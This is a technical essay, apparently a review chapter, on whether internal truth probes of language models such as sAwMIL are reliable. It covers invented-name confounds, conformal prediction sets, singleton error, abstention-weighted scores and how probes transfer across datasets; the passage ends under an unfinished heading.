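The "neither" statements in the sAwMIL study largely avoid the mismatch between world and model, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue in defending these statements. Outsiders can't search a model's training data to find out which facts are missing, so the study uses invented names instead. The argument is convincing about the labels. For these statements, m is probably close to zero, and most of the uncertainty about m concerns the true and false statements.

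Every "neither" statement pairs two invented names, while the true and false statements use real ones. A probe can therefore separate "neither" from the other labels by detecting unfamiliar names, without any information about whether the model's knowledge supports the claim. This is easy with sAwMIL because it takes the positive training tokens for its "neither" probe from the end of the sentence, which consists of an invented name and a full stop.

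Language models seem to have an internal signal for unfamiliar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in two Gemma 2 models, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few directions from a large set, and searched for directions active almost exclusively on known or on unknown entities.

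Some directions worked for all four types of entity, and the best ones were in the middle layers. The direction for unknown entities was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan", the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The last two names consist of ordinary words, so the direction responds to more than odd spelling. It was also more often active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

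The models use these directions. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the activations of the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-entity direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Adding the unknown-entity direction also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which retrieve facts about the entity through that attention.

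A probe for "neither" might be detecting this signal. It could still be useful, because a model that doesn't recognise a name usually can't know much about its bearer. But a model can also lack knowledge when it recognises every name in a statement. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, mention the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A detector of unfamiliar names would not flag this claim.

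The two explanations also lead to different predictions for "The city of Riga is located in Marbate". If the labels describe the model's knowledge and the model has learned where Riga is, the label should be "false", whereas a detector of unfamiliar names would probably label the statement "neither". A test set of statements that mix familiar and unfamiliar names would be easy to make. It would also help to compare sAwMIL's direction for "neither" with the unknown-entity direction in the same model.

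Ferrando and colleagues also found a direction related to uncertainty about the answer. They measured it in a small Gemma chat model just before the model answered, excluding questions it refused. A randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time. This is better than Ashok and May's near-chance result, perhaps because the questions were about particular entities, so many errors came from not knowing the entity. Multiple-choice errors may more often come from faulty reasoning about familiar things.

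Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. They suggest using facts from after a model's training period, or texts that reflect human uncertainty. Recent facts would address the problem with names only if the names were already familiar, as in a statement about the new manager of a famous football club, so new song titles would not be enough.

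### Fictional and invented cities

The statement "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is about a fictional place that probably appears in a model's training data. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compare statements of this kind with statements about invented names. The paper is a revised version of their study of how a probe's boundary moves when the definition of truth changes, and it covers 21 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

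They label both kinds of statement "neither" because neither kind is true or false of the real world. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a slightly different definition. A model that has read about Bikini Bottom may well have strong support for placing it in the Pacific, and the statement could then count as true for the model.

The study measures how many true statements lose the label "true" after a change. In the prompting experiment, the change is a list of 100 fictional or invented statements placed before the question. If a model called 200 true statements true without the list and only 100 of them with it, the retraction rate is 50%. These are the median rates across the models:

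| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with the letter patterns of real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with the letter patterns of fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the fiction | 17% | 29% |

Invented statements were much more disruptive than fictional ones. Spelling is unlikely to explain this, because one group of invented names imitates the letter patterns of the fictional names and had at least as large an effect as the other group. The models also gave lower next-word probabilities to the invented names than to the fictional ones, which suggests that the invented names were less familiar. But a switch from "true" to "neither true nor false" also counts as a retraction here. A hundred statements full of unknown names may prompt a model to choose "neither" more often without changing what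 it holds true about real cities.

In the probing experiment, Dies and colleagues retrained sAwMIL with the fictional or invented statements labelled "true", and measured what share of the real true statements the new probe no longer labelled true. The share was below 2% for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for words. For drugs and words, invented statements often had a larger effect than fictional ones, but the differences were small.

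Retraining changes the probe but not the model's activations, so these low rates don't show that the model's internal representation of truth is more stable than its answers. Adding more statements to the "true" class also tends to make a probe apply that label more often, so we should expect few retractions. The study is good evidence that familiarity affects how models answer, and that "neither" can include quite different cases. One could find out what sAwMIL's "neither" label detects by training it on invented statements only and testing it on fictional ones.

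### Why a prediction set is not a degree of belief

Even if the model's label for every statement were correct, a prediction set would not show how confident the model is that a statement is true. Gupta and colleagues distinguish a prediction set, which should contain the label, from a confidence interval, which should contain the label's probability. Suppose that every statement has exactly a 50% chance of being true, whatever its activation. The ideal confidence interval is then the single number 0.5. Prediction sets with 90% coverage can look like those of the pure-noise probe, with {true} for some statements, {false} for others and both labels for most, although every statement has the same probability of being true.

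Conformal p-values are not probabilities of truth either. In the example with 19 calibration statements, the Latvia statement has p-values of 0.50 for "true" and 0.05 for "false". These don't add up to 1, and the 0.50 doesn't mean the statement has an even chance of being true.

Sorting scores into bins does give probabilities with a guarantee. The researcher fixes the bins in advance and uses the share of true calibration statements in a bin as the probability for every new statement that falls into it. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with 90% confidence, the estimates for all b bins are simultaneously within

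√(2V · log(30b) / N) + 3 · log(30b) / N

of the correct values. Here N is the number of calibration statements in the bin, and V is the share of true ones times the share of false ones. With ten bins of 140 statements each, the margin for a bin in which 90% are true is about 21 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 1,000 statements in the bin. The formula is a worst-case bound, so the estimates will usually be closer than this, but a guaranteed probability clearly requires far more data than a guaranteed set.

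A calibrated probability would still measure how often claims are true, not how certain the model is of them. Suppose a model has firmly learned 1,000 claims about drugs from an unreliable source, and 700 of them are true. If the probe gives them all the same score, the calibrated probability for each claim is 0.7, even if the model treats every claim as certain.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad want a probe's output to measure how strongly the model supports a statement, and they describe sAwMIL's output as a calibrated three-way signal. The conformal step does not justify that description, because coverage is different from calibration and doesn't measure the model's support.

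### Four tests of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the probe gives the right labels on questions where the model can be expected to have true beliefs. The reasoning is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. This restricts the test to settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences. Conformal prediction does not solve this problem, because a probe for some other property has the same coverage as a probe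 for truth if the two properties coincide on the calibration and test statements.

Coherence requires the probe's answers to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased without changing its meaning. For example, if the probe labels a statement true, it should label the negation false. Coverage does not ensure this. In 1,000 pairs of a statement and its negation, an error level of 0.1 allows 200 misses among the 2,000 statements. A pair in which both statements get {true} contains only one miss, so a fifth of all pairs could get contradictory answers while coverage stays at the promised 90%. Counting these contradictions doesn't require labels for which statements are true in the world. But passing this test does not by itself show that a probe tracks the model's beliefs, because a probe for what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent.

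Uniformity means that the same representation, read in the same way, works across subjects. A direction that points towards truth for cities and away from it for numbers would not be uniform. The sAwMIL probe trained on word definitions did well on cities, which is some evidence of uniformity. It is weak evidence for the "neither" label, because both datasets rely on invented names.

Use means that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output. The steering experiments gave good evidence of this for sAwMIL's truth direction, but they measured the probability of the factually correct continuation. If a model has learned the wrong country for a city, tracking the probability of the country that the model itself gives would be more informative.

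## How set size trades against reliability

Someone who acts on a probe's definite answers needs to know how many of them are wrong, and coverage alone doesn't settle this. At 90% coverage, half of the pure-noise probe's definite answers were wrong, compared with about 0.4% for the more accurate of the two invented probes. Besides coverage, three measures help to explain the difference:

- Average set size is the average number of labels in a set.
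- The undecided share is the share of statements whose set is empty or has more than one label.
- Singleton error is the share of singletons that contain the wrong label.

Average set size is a common measure of how informative prediction sets are, but it can mislead for a truth probe. If half the sets are empty and half contain both labels, the average is 1, the same as for a probe that gives every statement a single label.

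### From coverage to singleton error

With two labels, an empty set always misses the correct label and a set with both labels never does. Every other miss is a wrong singleton. Suppose the miss rate is exactly α, a share e of the sets are empty, and a share d contain both labels. Wrong singletons then make up α − e of all statements, and singletons make up 1 − e − d, so

singleton error = (α − e) / (1 − e − d).

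For a linear truth probe with the usual nonconformity score, at least one of e and d is zero. The formula becomes (α − e)/(1 − e) if some sets are empty, and α/(1 − d) if some contain both labels.

At 90% coverage (α = 0.10), 100 of 1,000 prediction sets miss the true label. If 80 sets are empty and the other 920 are singletons, the empty sets account for 80 misses and the remaining 20 are wrong answers among the singletons, an error rate of 2.2%. If no sets are empty and 250 contain both labels, all 100 misses are wrong answers among the 750 singletons, an error rate of 13.3%.

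With three labels, a two-label set can also miss the correct label, so α/(1 − d) becomes an upper bound on the error rate among singletons, where d is now the share of sets with two or more labels. If 25 of the 250 undecided sets in the example miss the correct label, only 75 singletons are wrong, an error rate of 10%.

The idea of accepting only singleton sets predates truth probes. Linusson, Johansson and colleagues developed one version in *Classification with Reject Option Using Conformal Prediction* (2018). *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (2023) proposed two algorithms for estimating the accuracy or precision of the accepted answers. García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas extended the approach to more than two labels in *Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction* (2024).

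Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues argue that the earlier two-label work, including both of those papers, did not use the correct singleton error rates. They prove the formula above for a setting where the correct label becomes available after each prediction and is added to the calibration data. With a fixed calibration set, as in most truth-probe studies, the formula holds only approximately, because the realised miss rate differs from α.

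### Estimating the error without new labels

The formula is useful because a user can count empty sets and singletons without knowing any correct labels. If 2,000 new statements produce 160 empty sets and 1,840 singletons at α = 0.10, we expect about 200 misses. All 160 empty sets are misses, so about 40 of the singletons, or 2.2%, should be wrong.

This estimate is rough because the realised miss rate varies. With 1,398 calibration statements, its standard deviation is 0.8 percentage points, or 16 misses in 2,000 statements. If the realised miss rate were one standard deviation below or above the target, the singleton error would be 1.3% or 3.0% respectively. The estimate would be negative here if more than 200 sets were empty.

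A more cautious user can run the probe at a stricter error level. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use a standard result: with n calibration statements, running at

α − √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

keeps the realised miss rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = 0.10, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,398, the stricter level is 0.067. If 5% of the sets are then empty and the rest are singletons, the singleton error is at most (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or 5.3%, with 95% confidence. Their published bound has 0.067 in place of 0.10 in this calculation, which would give 1.8%. This appears to be a slip, since the realised miss rate exceeds 0.067 in about half of all calibration draws.

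The same calculation works within any group the user can recognise, such as negated statements. If 500 negated statements, calibrated as a separate group, give 30 empty sets and 470 singletons, the estimated error among the singletons is (50 − 30)/470, or 4.3%. The calculation doesn't work separately for true and false statements, because the user doesn't know which new statements are true.

### When one answer is less reliable than the other

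Singleton error averages over the answers "true" and "false", which can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose a probe answers every statement and has 90% coverage for each label, and that 900 of 1,000 statements are true:

| Probe's answer | Correct | Wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 810 | 10 | 1.2% |
| False | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Half of the statements labelled false are actually true, even though the overall error is 10% and calibrating each label separately has worked as intended. This happens because true statements are nine times as common as false ones, so the 10% of true statements wrongly labelled false are as numerous as the 90% of false statements correctly labelled false. Anyone who uses a probe to catch rare falsehoods should therefore report the error rate among the statements given each answer, as well as the coverage for each label.

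### Choosing the error level

Lowering the error level α leaves more statements undecided only while α is below the probe's own error rate, which is the share of statements it gets wrong when it answers all of them. The following table shows this for the less accurate of the two invented probes, which has an error rate of 16%. The figures are calculated for a large calibration set.

| α | Both labels | Empty set | Average set size | Singleton error |
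|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62% | 0% | 1.62 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 0% | 1.31 | 7.3% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 0% | 1.14 | 11.6% |
| 0.16 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 16% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 8% | 0.92 | 13.4% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 23% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 0.36 | 0% | 31% | 0.69 | 7.3% |

The undecided share is smallest at α = 0.16 and grows as α rises or falls from there. Tightening α from 0.30 to 0.16 therefore leaves fewer statements undecided. It also raises the singleton error, because the probe now labels the statements closest to its boundary.

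In the rows for α = 0.05 and α = 0.36, the probe gives the same definite answers, labelling a statement when its score is more than about 0.65 from the boundary and leaving the rest undecided. The error level looks seven times as high in the second row because empty sets count as misses and sets with both labels don't. This makes α a confusing control for this kind of probe. A plot of singleton error against the undecided share would show the trade-off directly.

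Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues recommend such plots, which they call error-reject curves. With other nonconformity scores, two error levels can leave the same share undecided but give different singleton errors, as happened with their nearest-neighbour score on the chemicals dataset. They advise choosing the level with the lower singleton error. In a test on spam email, very low error rates were possible, but perhaps only with more rejections than a user would accept.

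The best point on the curve depends on what happens to undecided statements. If an expert has to check each one and mistakes do little harm, a higher error rate may be worth accepting. A user who picks α from the curve should plot the curve using labelled statements outside the calibration set.

### What sAwMIL left undecided

The sAwMIL results show the same pattern. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used α = 0.1 everywhere, but the probe's own error rate varied between datasets and models. They don't report that rate directly, but it can be estimated from the MCC over all statements if the probe gives each label about as often as that label is correct. The undecided share and singleton error below come from their breakdown of the probe's answers.

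| Model and dataset | Estimated own error | Undecided share | Singleton error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, cities | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Llama-3-8B, drugs | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| Gemma-7B chat, drugs | 20% | 31% | 13% |

With Llama-3-8B, the probe left about 10% of statements undecided on both cities and drugs. On cities, the undecided sets are empty because the probe's error rate is below α, while on drugs its error rate is above α, so the undecided sets must contain several labels. If the sets on drugs were empty too, they would count as errors on top of the roughly 10% of statements that got a wrong answer, and coverage would be about 80%.

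In the word definitions dataset, the share of undecided statements rises on both sides of the minimum. sAwMIL left almost nothing undecided with the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, whose estimated error rates are just below 10%. With the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, whose estimated error is about 12%, it left 10% of true and false statements undecided. With the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, it left 6–7% undecided, more than with the three models whose error rates are near α, even though the probe's estimated error is only 6%.

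For 14 of the 16 models, the undecided share of true or false statements ranged from 9% to 19% on cities, 6% to 35% on drugs and 0% to 11% on words. In each of these cases, at most 5% of the "neither" statements were undecided. Comparing undecided shares at a single α therefore gives little evidence about which probe is better.

### Scores that leave out undecided statements

Excluding undecided statements raises a probe's score because they are the hardest ones, and the increase is largest when the probe leaves many undecided. On statements about drugs, the probe for the chat version of Gemma-7B left almost a third undecided, and excluding them raised its MCC from 0.68 to 0.83. The probe for the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B left only about 17% undecided, and its MCC rose from 0.76 to 0.85. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 0.08 to 0.02.

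For both drug rows in the table, the MCC calculated from the published breakdown of answers is about 0.03 lower than the published score without undecided statements, so the breakdown and the score probably come from different calculations.

One way to correct for abstention is to multiply the MCC on answered statements by the share answered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use this acceptance-weighted MCC to evaluate prompting, where some models rarely gave a usable answer. The base version of Gemma-7B answered only about 11% of the drug statements, so its weighted score could not exceed about 0.11, even if all those answers were correct.

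Applying the same weighting to sAwMIL gives these results:

| Model and dataset | MCC, all statements | MCC, answered only | Acceptance-weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, cities | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, drugs | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-7B chat, drugs | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Wherever the probe abstained, the weighted score is lower than the score for answering every statement. The weighting gives an undecided statement no credit, which is roughly what a random guess would earn. Abstaining therefore lowers the score whenever the probe's best guess beats chance, even if a wrong answer would do serious harm. The weighted score helps identify probes that hardly ever answer, but users can't judge from it whether abstaining was worthwhile. For that, they need a score that sets a penalty for each undecided statement, as Chow's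 rule does.

### Prediction sets from a model's answers

Conformal prediction also works with a model's output probabilities instead of a probe. *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Nechita, 2026) applied it to more than 10,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking website, checked between 2007 and January 2026. The models were the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which also appear in the sAwMIL study. Each model chose among PolitiFact's six ratings in a multiple-choice format, and Nechita tested three nonconformity scores.

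At 90% coverage, the sets typically contained both true and false ratings, so they couldn't be used to tell even whether a claim was true or false. At the same coverage target, the sets were much smaller when the model was given PolitiFact's article about the claim, and Nechita judged them small enough to help a human fact-checker.

The contrast with sAwMIL's mostly single-label sets doesn't show that activations are more informative than answers, because political claims are harder to judge than statements about which country a city is in, and six ratings are harder to separate than three labels. The article also explains the fact-checkers' reasoning, so the second condition tests reading comprehension more than knowledge. A fair comparison would run a probe and a prompt on the same claims.

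### Guarantees for the answers a probe gives

Several methods guarantee coverage for the statements a user acts on. One such guarantee is selection-conditional coverage, which requires 90% coverage among the selected statements. If the selection rule is fixed in advance, such as "probe score above 2", it is enough to calibrate on only the calibration statements that satisfy it. Coverage is harder to guarantee when the selection rule depends on the data.

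Suppose a user picks the 100 highest-scoring of 1,000 new statements. For each selected statement, *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) keeps only the calibration statements that the same rule would have selected in its place. Here, those are the ones that score above the 101st-highest-scoring new statement. The selected statement is exchangeable with these calibration statements, so the usual rank argument applies.

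Using only the calibration statements that pass the selection makes the calibration set smaller. If 140 of 1,398 pass, the standard deviation of the realised coverage rises from 0.8 to about 2.5 percentage points. The guarantee still applies to label sets rather than single labels. If more than 10% of the 140 are false, many of the selected statements will get both labels, so the user will have fewer definite answers than expected.

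Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), replaces the miss rate with another average loss. The loss must have an upper limit and must not increase as the sets grow. For a truth probe, it could be 1 for a wrong definite answer and 0 for a correct answer or an undecided statement. The user then chooses the narrowest undecided band for which

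(wrong definite answers in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

In the example with 19 calibration statements, the probe got two wrong, with nonconformity scores of 0.2 and 0.7. Setting α = 0.1 allows only one wrong answer, so the band must extend to 0.2, as it does in ordinary conformal prediction. Setting α = 0.2 allows three, so no band is needed, whereas ordinary conformal prediction gave the empty set to every statement within 0.3 of the boundary. Unlike in ordinary conformal prediction, raising α cannot leave more statements undecided.

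However, this limits wrong answers as a share of all statements. If α is 0.02 and the probe answers only half of the statements, up to 4% of its answers can be wrong. The method doesn't apply to singleton error, because widening the band can raise the error rate among the remaining answers by removing proportionally more correct answers than wrong ones.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a rule that limits the error rate among definite answers. It starts with a strict cut-off and lowers it step by step until a statistical test fails to show that the error rate is below the target. If 200 calibration statements pass a cut-off, at most four of them (2%) can be labelled wrongly for the test to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. This margin for chance, which Ashok and May's rule lacks, leaves more statements undecided.

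Another approach is to change the nonconformity score so that more sets contain a single label, as *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) does. With three labels, a statement whose set contains two is already undecided, so adding the third loses no definite answer and removes any chance of a miss. This leaves more of the allowed misses for other statements, so more of them can get a single label.

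A score that produces more singletons doesn't necessarily make them more reliable. In the earlier three-label example, 25 of the 250 undecided sets missed the correct label, and 75 of the 750 singletons were wrong. Suppose a new score reduces the undecided sets to 200 and puts all three labels in each, so none of them can miss the correct label. If coverage stays at 90%, all 100 misses are among the 800 singletons, and the singleton error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

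## When new statements differ from the calibration statements

The coverage guarantee requires the new statement to be exchangeable with the calibration statements, and in practice it often isn't. For example, someone might calibrate a probe on statements about cities and apply it to statements about drugs, calibrate it on affirmative sentences and apply it to negated ones, or calibrate it on single statements and use it to check a model's answers to maths problems. The new nonconformity score then comes from a different distribution, so it is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, and coverage can be far from 1 − α.

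### What a change can do to coverage

The more accurate of the two invented probes shows how much depends on the kind of change. Its scores average 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, and at α = 0.1 it gives the empty set to statements within 0.72 of the boundary. Suppose that the user keeps this threshold for a new batch, half of it true:

| Change in the new statements | Coverage | Undecided | Singleton error |
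|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Harder subject (averages of 1 and −1) | 61% | 35% | 6.6% |
| Every score rises by 1.5 | 71% | 24% | 7.3% |
| True and false swap sides | 0.3% | 10% | 99.6% |

A new wording could raise every score. Coverage of false statements would then fall to 41%, while almost every true statement would keep its correct label. On negated statements, the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues swapped true and false.

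The user can sometimes detect a problem without labels. An empty set always misses the correct label, so if 35% of the sets are empty, coverage is at most 65%. But the swap leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged, and the share of empty sets stays at 10%. The user would need labelled statements from the new source to detect the swap.

If the user has calibrated each label separately, the coverage of each label stays the same when the new batch has a higher proportion of false statements than the calibration set, as long as the scores within each label are distributed as before.

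### A bound on the lost coverage

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how far coverage can fall. The limit uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

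Take the whole sequence of n calibration statements followed by the new one, and swap the new one with calibration statement i. Let d_i be the distance between the distributions of the sequence before and after the swap. Then

lost coverage ≤ Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i),

where each w_i is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance. Ordinary conformal prediction sets every weight to 1. Under exchangeability a swap changes nothing, so every d_i is 0 and no coverage is lost. If the statements are independent, d_i is at most 2D − D², where D is the distance between the source of statement i and the source of the new statement.

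Suppose that 900 of 1,000 calibration statements come from the same source as the new statement, and 100 come from another subject with D = 0.5. For those 100, d_i is at most 0.75. The loss is then at most 100 × 0.75 / 1,001, or about 7.5 percentage points, so coverage is at least 82.5%. If all 1,000 come from the other subject, the loss could be about 75 points, which leaves a guaranteed coverage of only about 15%.

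The same bound holds for distances between nonconformity scores in place of distances between statements, and these are often much smaller. The activations for two subjects may hardly overlap, while the probe's scores for them overlap a great deal. A change that the probe ignores can't affect coverage at all. (The probe's indifference to the second number in the invented-city activation was a weakness when the aim was to spot strange statements, but here it helps.)

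The bound can be loose. For the harder subject in the table, the distance D between the old and new scores is 0.38, which gives a possible loss of 62 points, compared with an actual loss of 29. When all calibration statements come from one source, a simpler argument limits the loss to D, or 38 points, because the threshold doesn't depend on the new statement. Calculating D requires the scores of correct labels in the new source, which the user usually lacks, so the bound is more useful for understanding what makes a change harmful than for certifying a particular probe.

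### Probes on seven sets of questions

Azizian and colleagues found that these changes were large for real probes. Their probes predict whether the answer a model has just written is correct. The training labels came from a second language model, which compared each answer with a reference. The main experiments used activations from the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, at the token that ends the answer.

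The seven question sets covered general knowledge (Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (TriviaQA and SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), simple arithmetic (SVAMP) and longer maths word problems (GSM8K). Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA worked fairly well on the other two. For most other pairs of sets, a probe trained on one set did much worse on the other than a probe trained on that other set, especially when biology or maths was paired with a different subject.

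Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5, but the pair trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions was above 0.7. The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title overstates how different the directions are. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Pairs with more similar directions transferred better, but similarity accounted for only about a third of the variation in transfer.

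Adding training tasks didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six sets still lost much of their performance on the seventh, and so did a more flexible probe made of 16 small networks. Azizian and colleagues also used labelled answers from the target set to find the best combination of the directions from the other six sets, but it still performed worse than a probe trained directly on the target set.

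However, a single linear probe trained on all seven sets was only slightly worse than seven separate ones. So this model has a direction that works reasonably well for every task, even if training on six tasks doesn't find it. This counts against the paper's conclusion that the geometries of truth are irreconcilable. But the comparison measured only how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones within each set, so the sets might still need different thresholds.

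### A cautious threshold on an unfamiliar task

Azizian and colleagues then tried to make up for poor transfer with caution. They trained a probe on six sets and used it to endorse answers on the seventh, aiming to endorse at most 30% of the wrong ones. The guarantee they wanted has the form

P(score > τ, given that the answer is wrong) ≤ 0.3.

τ depends only on the wrong calibration answers. With 99 of them, τ is the 70th smallest of their scores, and a new wrong answer from the same source exceeds it with probability 30/100. This is the same as calibrating the label "wrong" separately and endorsing an answer when that label's p-value is at most 0.3.

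The guarantee is one-sided because it does not limit how many right answers the probe fails to endorse. With a threshold above every possible score, the probe satisfies the guarantee but endorses nothing. Evaluating the probe therefore also requires measuring recall, the share of right answers that it endorses.

| Threshold | Wrong answers endorsed, mean | Wrong answers endorsed, 80th percentile | Recall, mean |
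|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (the probe's own boundary) | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The conformal threshold meets the target on average, but in about a fifth of the tests, the probe labelled 47% or more of the wrong answers as true. A user with one unfamiliar task can't tell whether the probe will do this badly on it.

The conformal threshold does better than the plain one on both averages, even though raising a probe's threshold on a given task lowers both rates. Calibration must therefore have raised the threshold in some tests and lowered it in others.

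When the probe's direction is wrong, a stricter threshold greatly reduces recall, as an invented example shows. Suppose that on the familiar tasks right answers score 1 on average and wrong ones −1, with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of −0.48, the probe accepts 30% of the wrong answers and 93% of the right ones. On the new task the direction is nearly useless, with averages of 0.1 and −0.1, and at the same threshold the probe accepts 65% of the wrong answers. Raising the threshold to 0.42 brings that back to 30%, but the probe then accepts only 37% of the right answers. If the threshold is raised until the probe accepts 9% of the wrong answers, it accepts 13% of the right ones. Moving the threshold changes how many answers the probe accepts from the top of the ranking, but it can't improve a ranking that is close to random.

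The multi-task method, which Azizian and colleagues took from Park and colleagues, assumes that the new task and the calibration tasks are drawn from the same population of tasks. This is more plausible than assuming that maths answers are exchangeable with biology answers, but the method requires many tasks. With six calibration tasks, a seventh has a 1 in 7 chance of being the worst of the seven, so without further assumptions nobody can guarantee a useful limit that holds for more than 86% of new tasks.

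Azizian and colleagues split their calibration tasks at random into pieces of 1,000 answers, to match the original method's experiments. Two pieces of one task resemble each other far more than a new task resembles either, so splitting doesn't make the calibration tasks more varied. The measured rate of 0.09 is encouraging, but I would not read it as evidence that the guarantee holds.

### Moving sAwMIL to a new subject

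Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reached a more optimistic conclusion about transfer. They trained sAwMIL on each of their three datasets and tested it on the other two. These are the average MCCs over the 16 models:

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on drugs | Tested on words | Average on the two new datasets | Same average, undecided statements left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
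| Drugs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Word definitions were the best training data, perhaps because they cover many topics. Transfer was better in chat models (0.77 on average) than in base models (0.68). The two-label probes did worse than sAwMIL, averaging between 0.21 and 0.62 when they read the last token. The three-label support vector machine came close to sAwMIL, at 0.61, 0.74 and 0.77 without abstaining, so the third label again seems to account for most of sAwMIL's advantage over the two-label probes.

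Part of this transfer may come from recognising invented names, which appear in all three datasets. A probe that labelled every "neither" statement correctly and guessed at random between true and false for the rest would have an MCC of about 0.42 on cities, 0.30 on drugs and 0.55 on words. The probe trained on cities scored 0.63 on words, only slightly above 0.55. The probe trained on words scored 0.90 on cities, far above 0.42, so it must also have carried over a good deal of information about truth.

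As in the earlier tests, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report the layer with the highest MCC on the test data, which inflates the results. In one biomedical Llama, the probe trained on city statements worked best on other city statements at a layer 42% of the way through the model, but worked best on drug statements at a layer 90% of the way through. Someone without labelled drug statements would not know to use the later layer.

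### Why abstaining helps without a guarantee

Leaving out undecided statements raises the average MCC from 0.63 to 0.82 for the probe trained on cities, so the leading label's margin is still related to its reliability on a new subject. Coverage may still not be 90%, because the threshold comes from city statements, whose scores are not exchangeable with those of drug statements.

In this case, coverage almost certainly falls short. With the threshold from cities, no set contains two labels, so coverage on a new subject can't exceed the probe's accuracy there. If the probe gives each label about as often as that label is correct, an MCC of 0.62 on drugs corresponds to an accuracy, and therefore a maximum coverage, of about 77%.

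### Why the two studies disagree about transfer

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use probes to label statements that they wrote themselves, including many falsehoods that a model would be unlikely to produce, whereas Azizian and colleagues label the model's own answers. The model assigned its wrong answers enough probability to generate them, so its activations may contain little sign of the errors. Ashok and May's probe performed close to chance on a similar task.

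The seven question sets also differ more from one another than the statements about cities, drugs and words do. Those statements cover different subjects but all have the same simple form, while the question sets range from recalling a fact to working through a maths problem. Azizian and colleagues' probes did transfer between question sets with similar tasks, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Their paper also cites an earlier study of reasoning problems, in which probes transferred between similar datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed.

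The choice of layer favours sAwMIL, which widens the gap between the results further. Azizian and colleagues used the last layer for their main results, which is probably not the best place to look for truth, although they report similar results at three quarters of the model's depth.

On balance, a probe can carry over to a new subject with some loss of accuracy if the statements keep the same form. We have much less reason to expect this when the task changes. Even good transfer doesn't preserve coverage, because a small shift in the scores is enough to make the old threshold wrong.

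### Weighting the calibration statements

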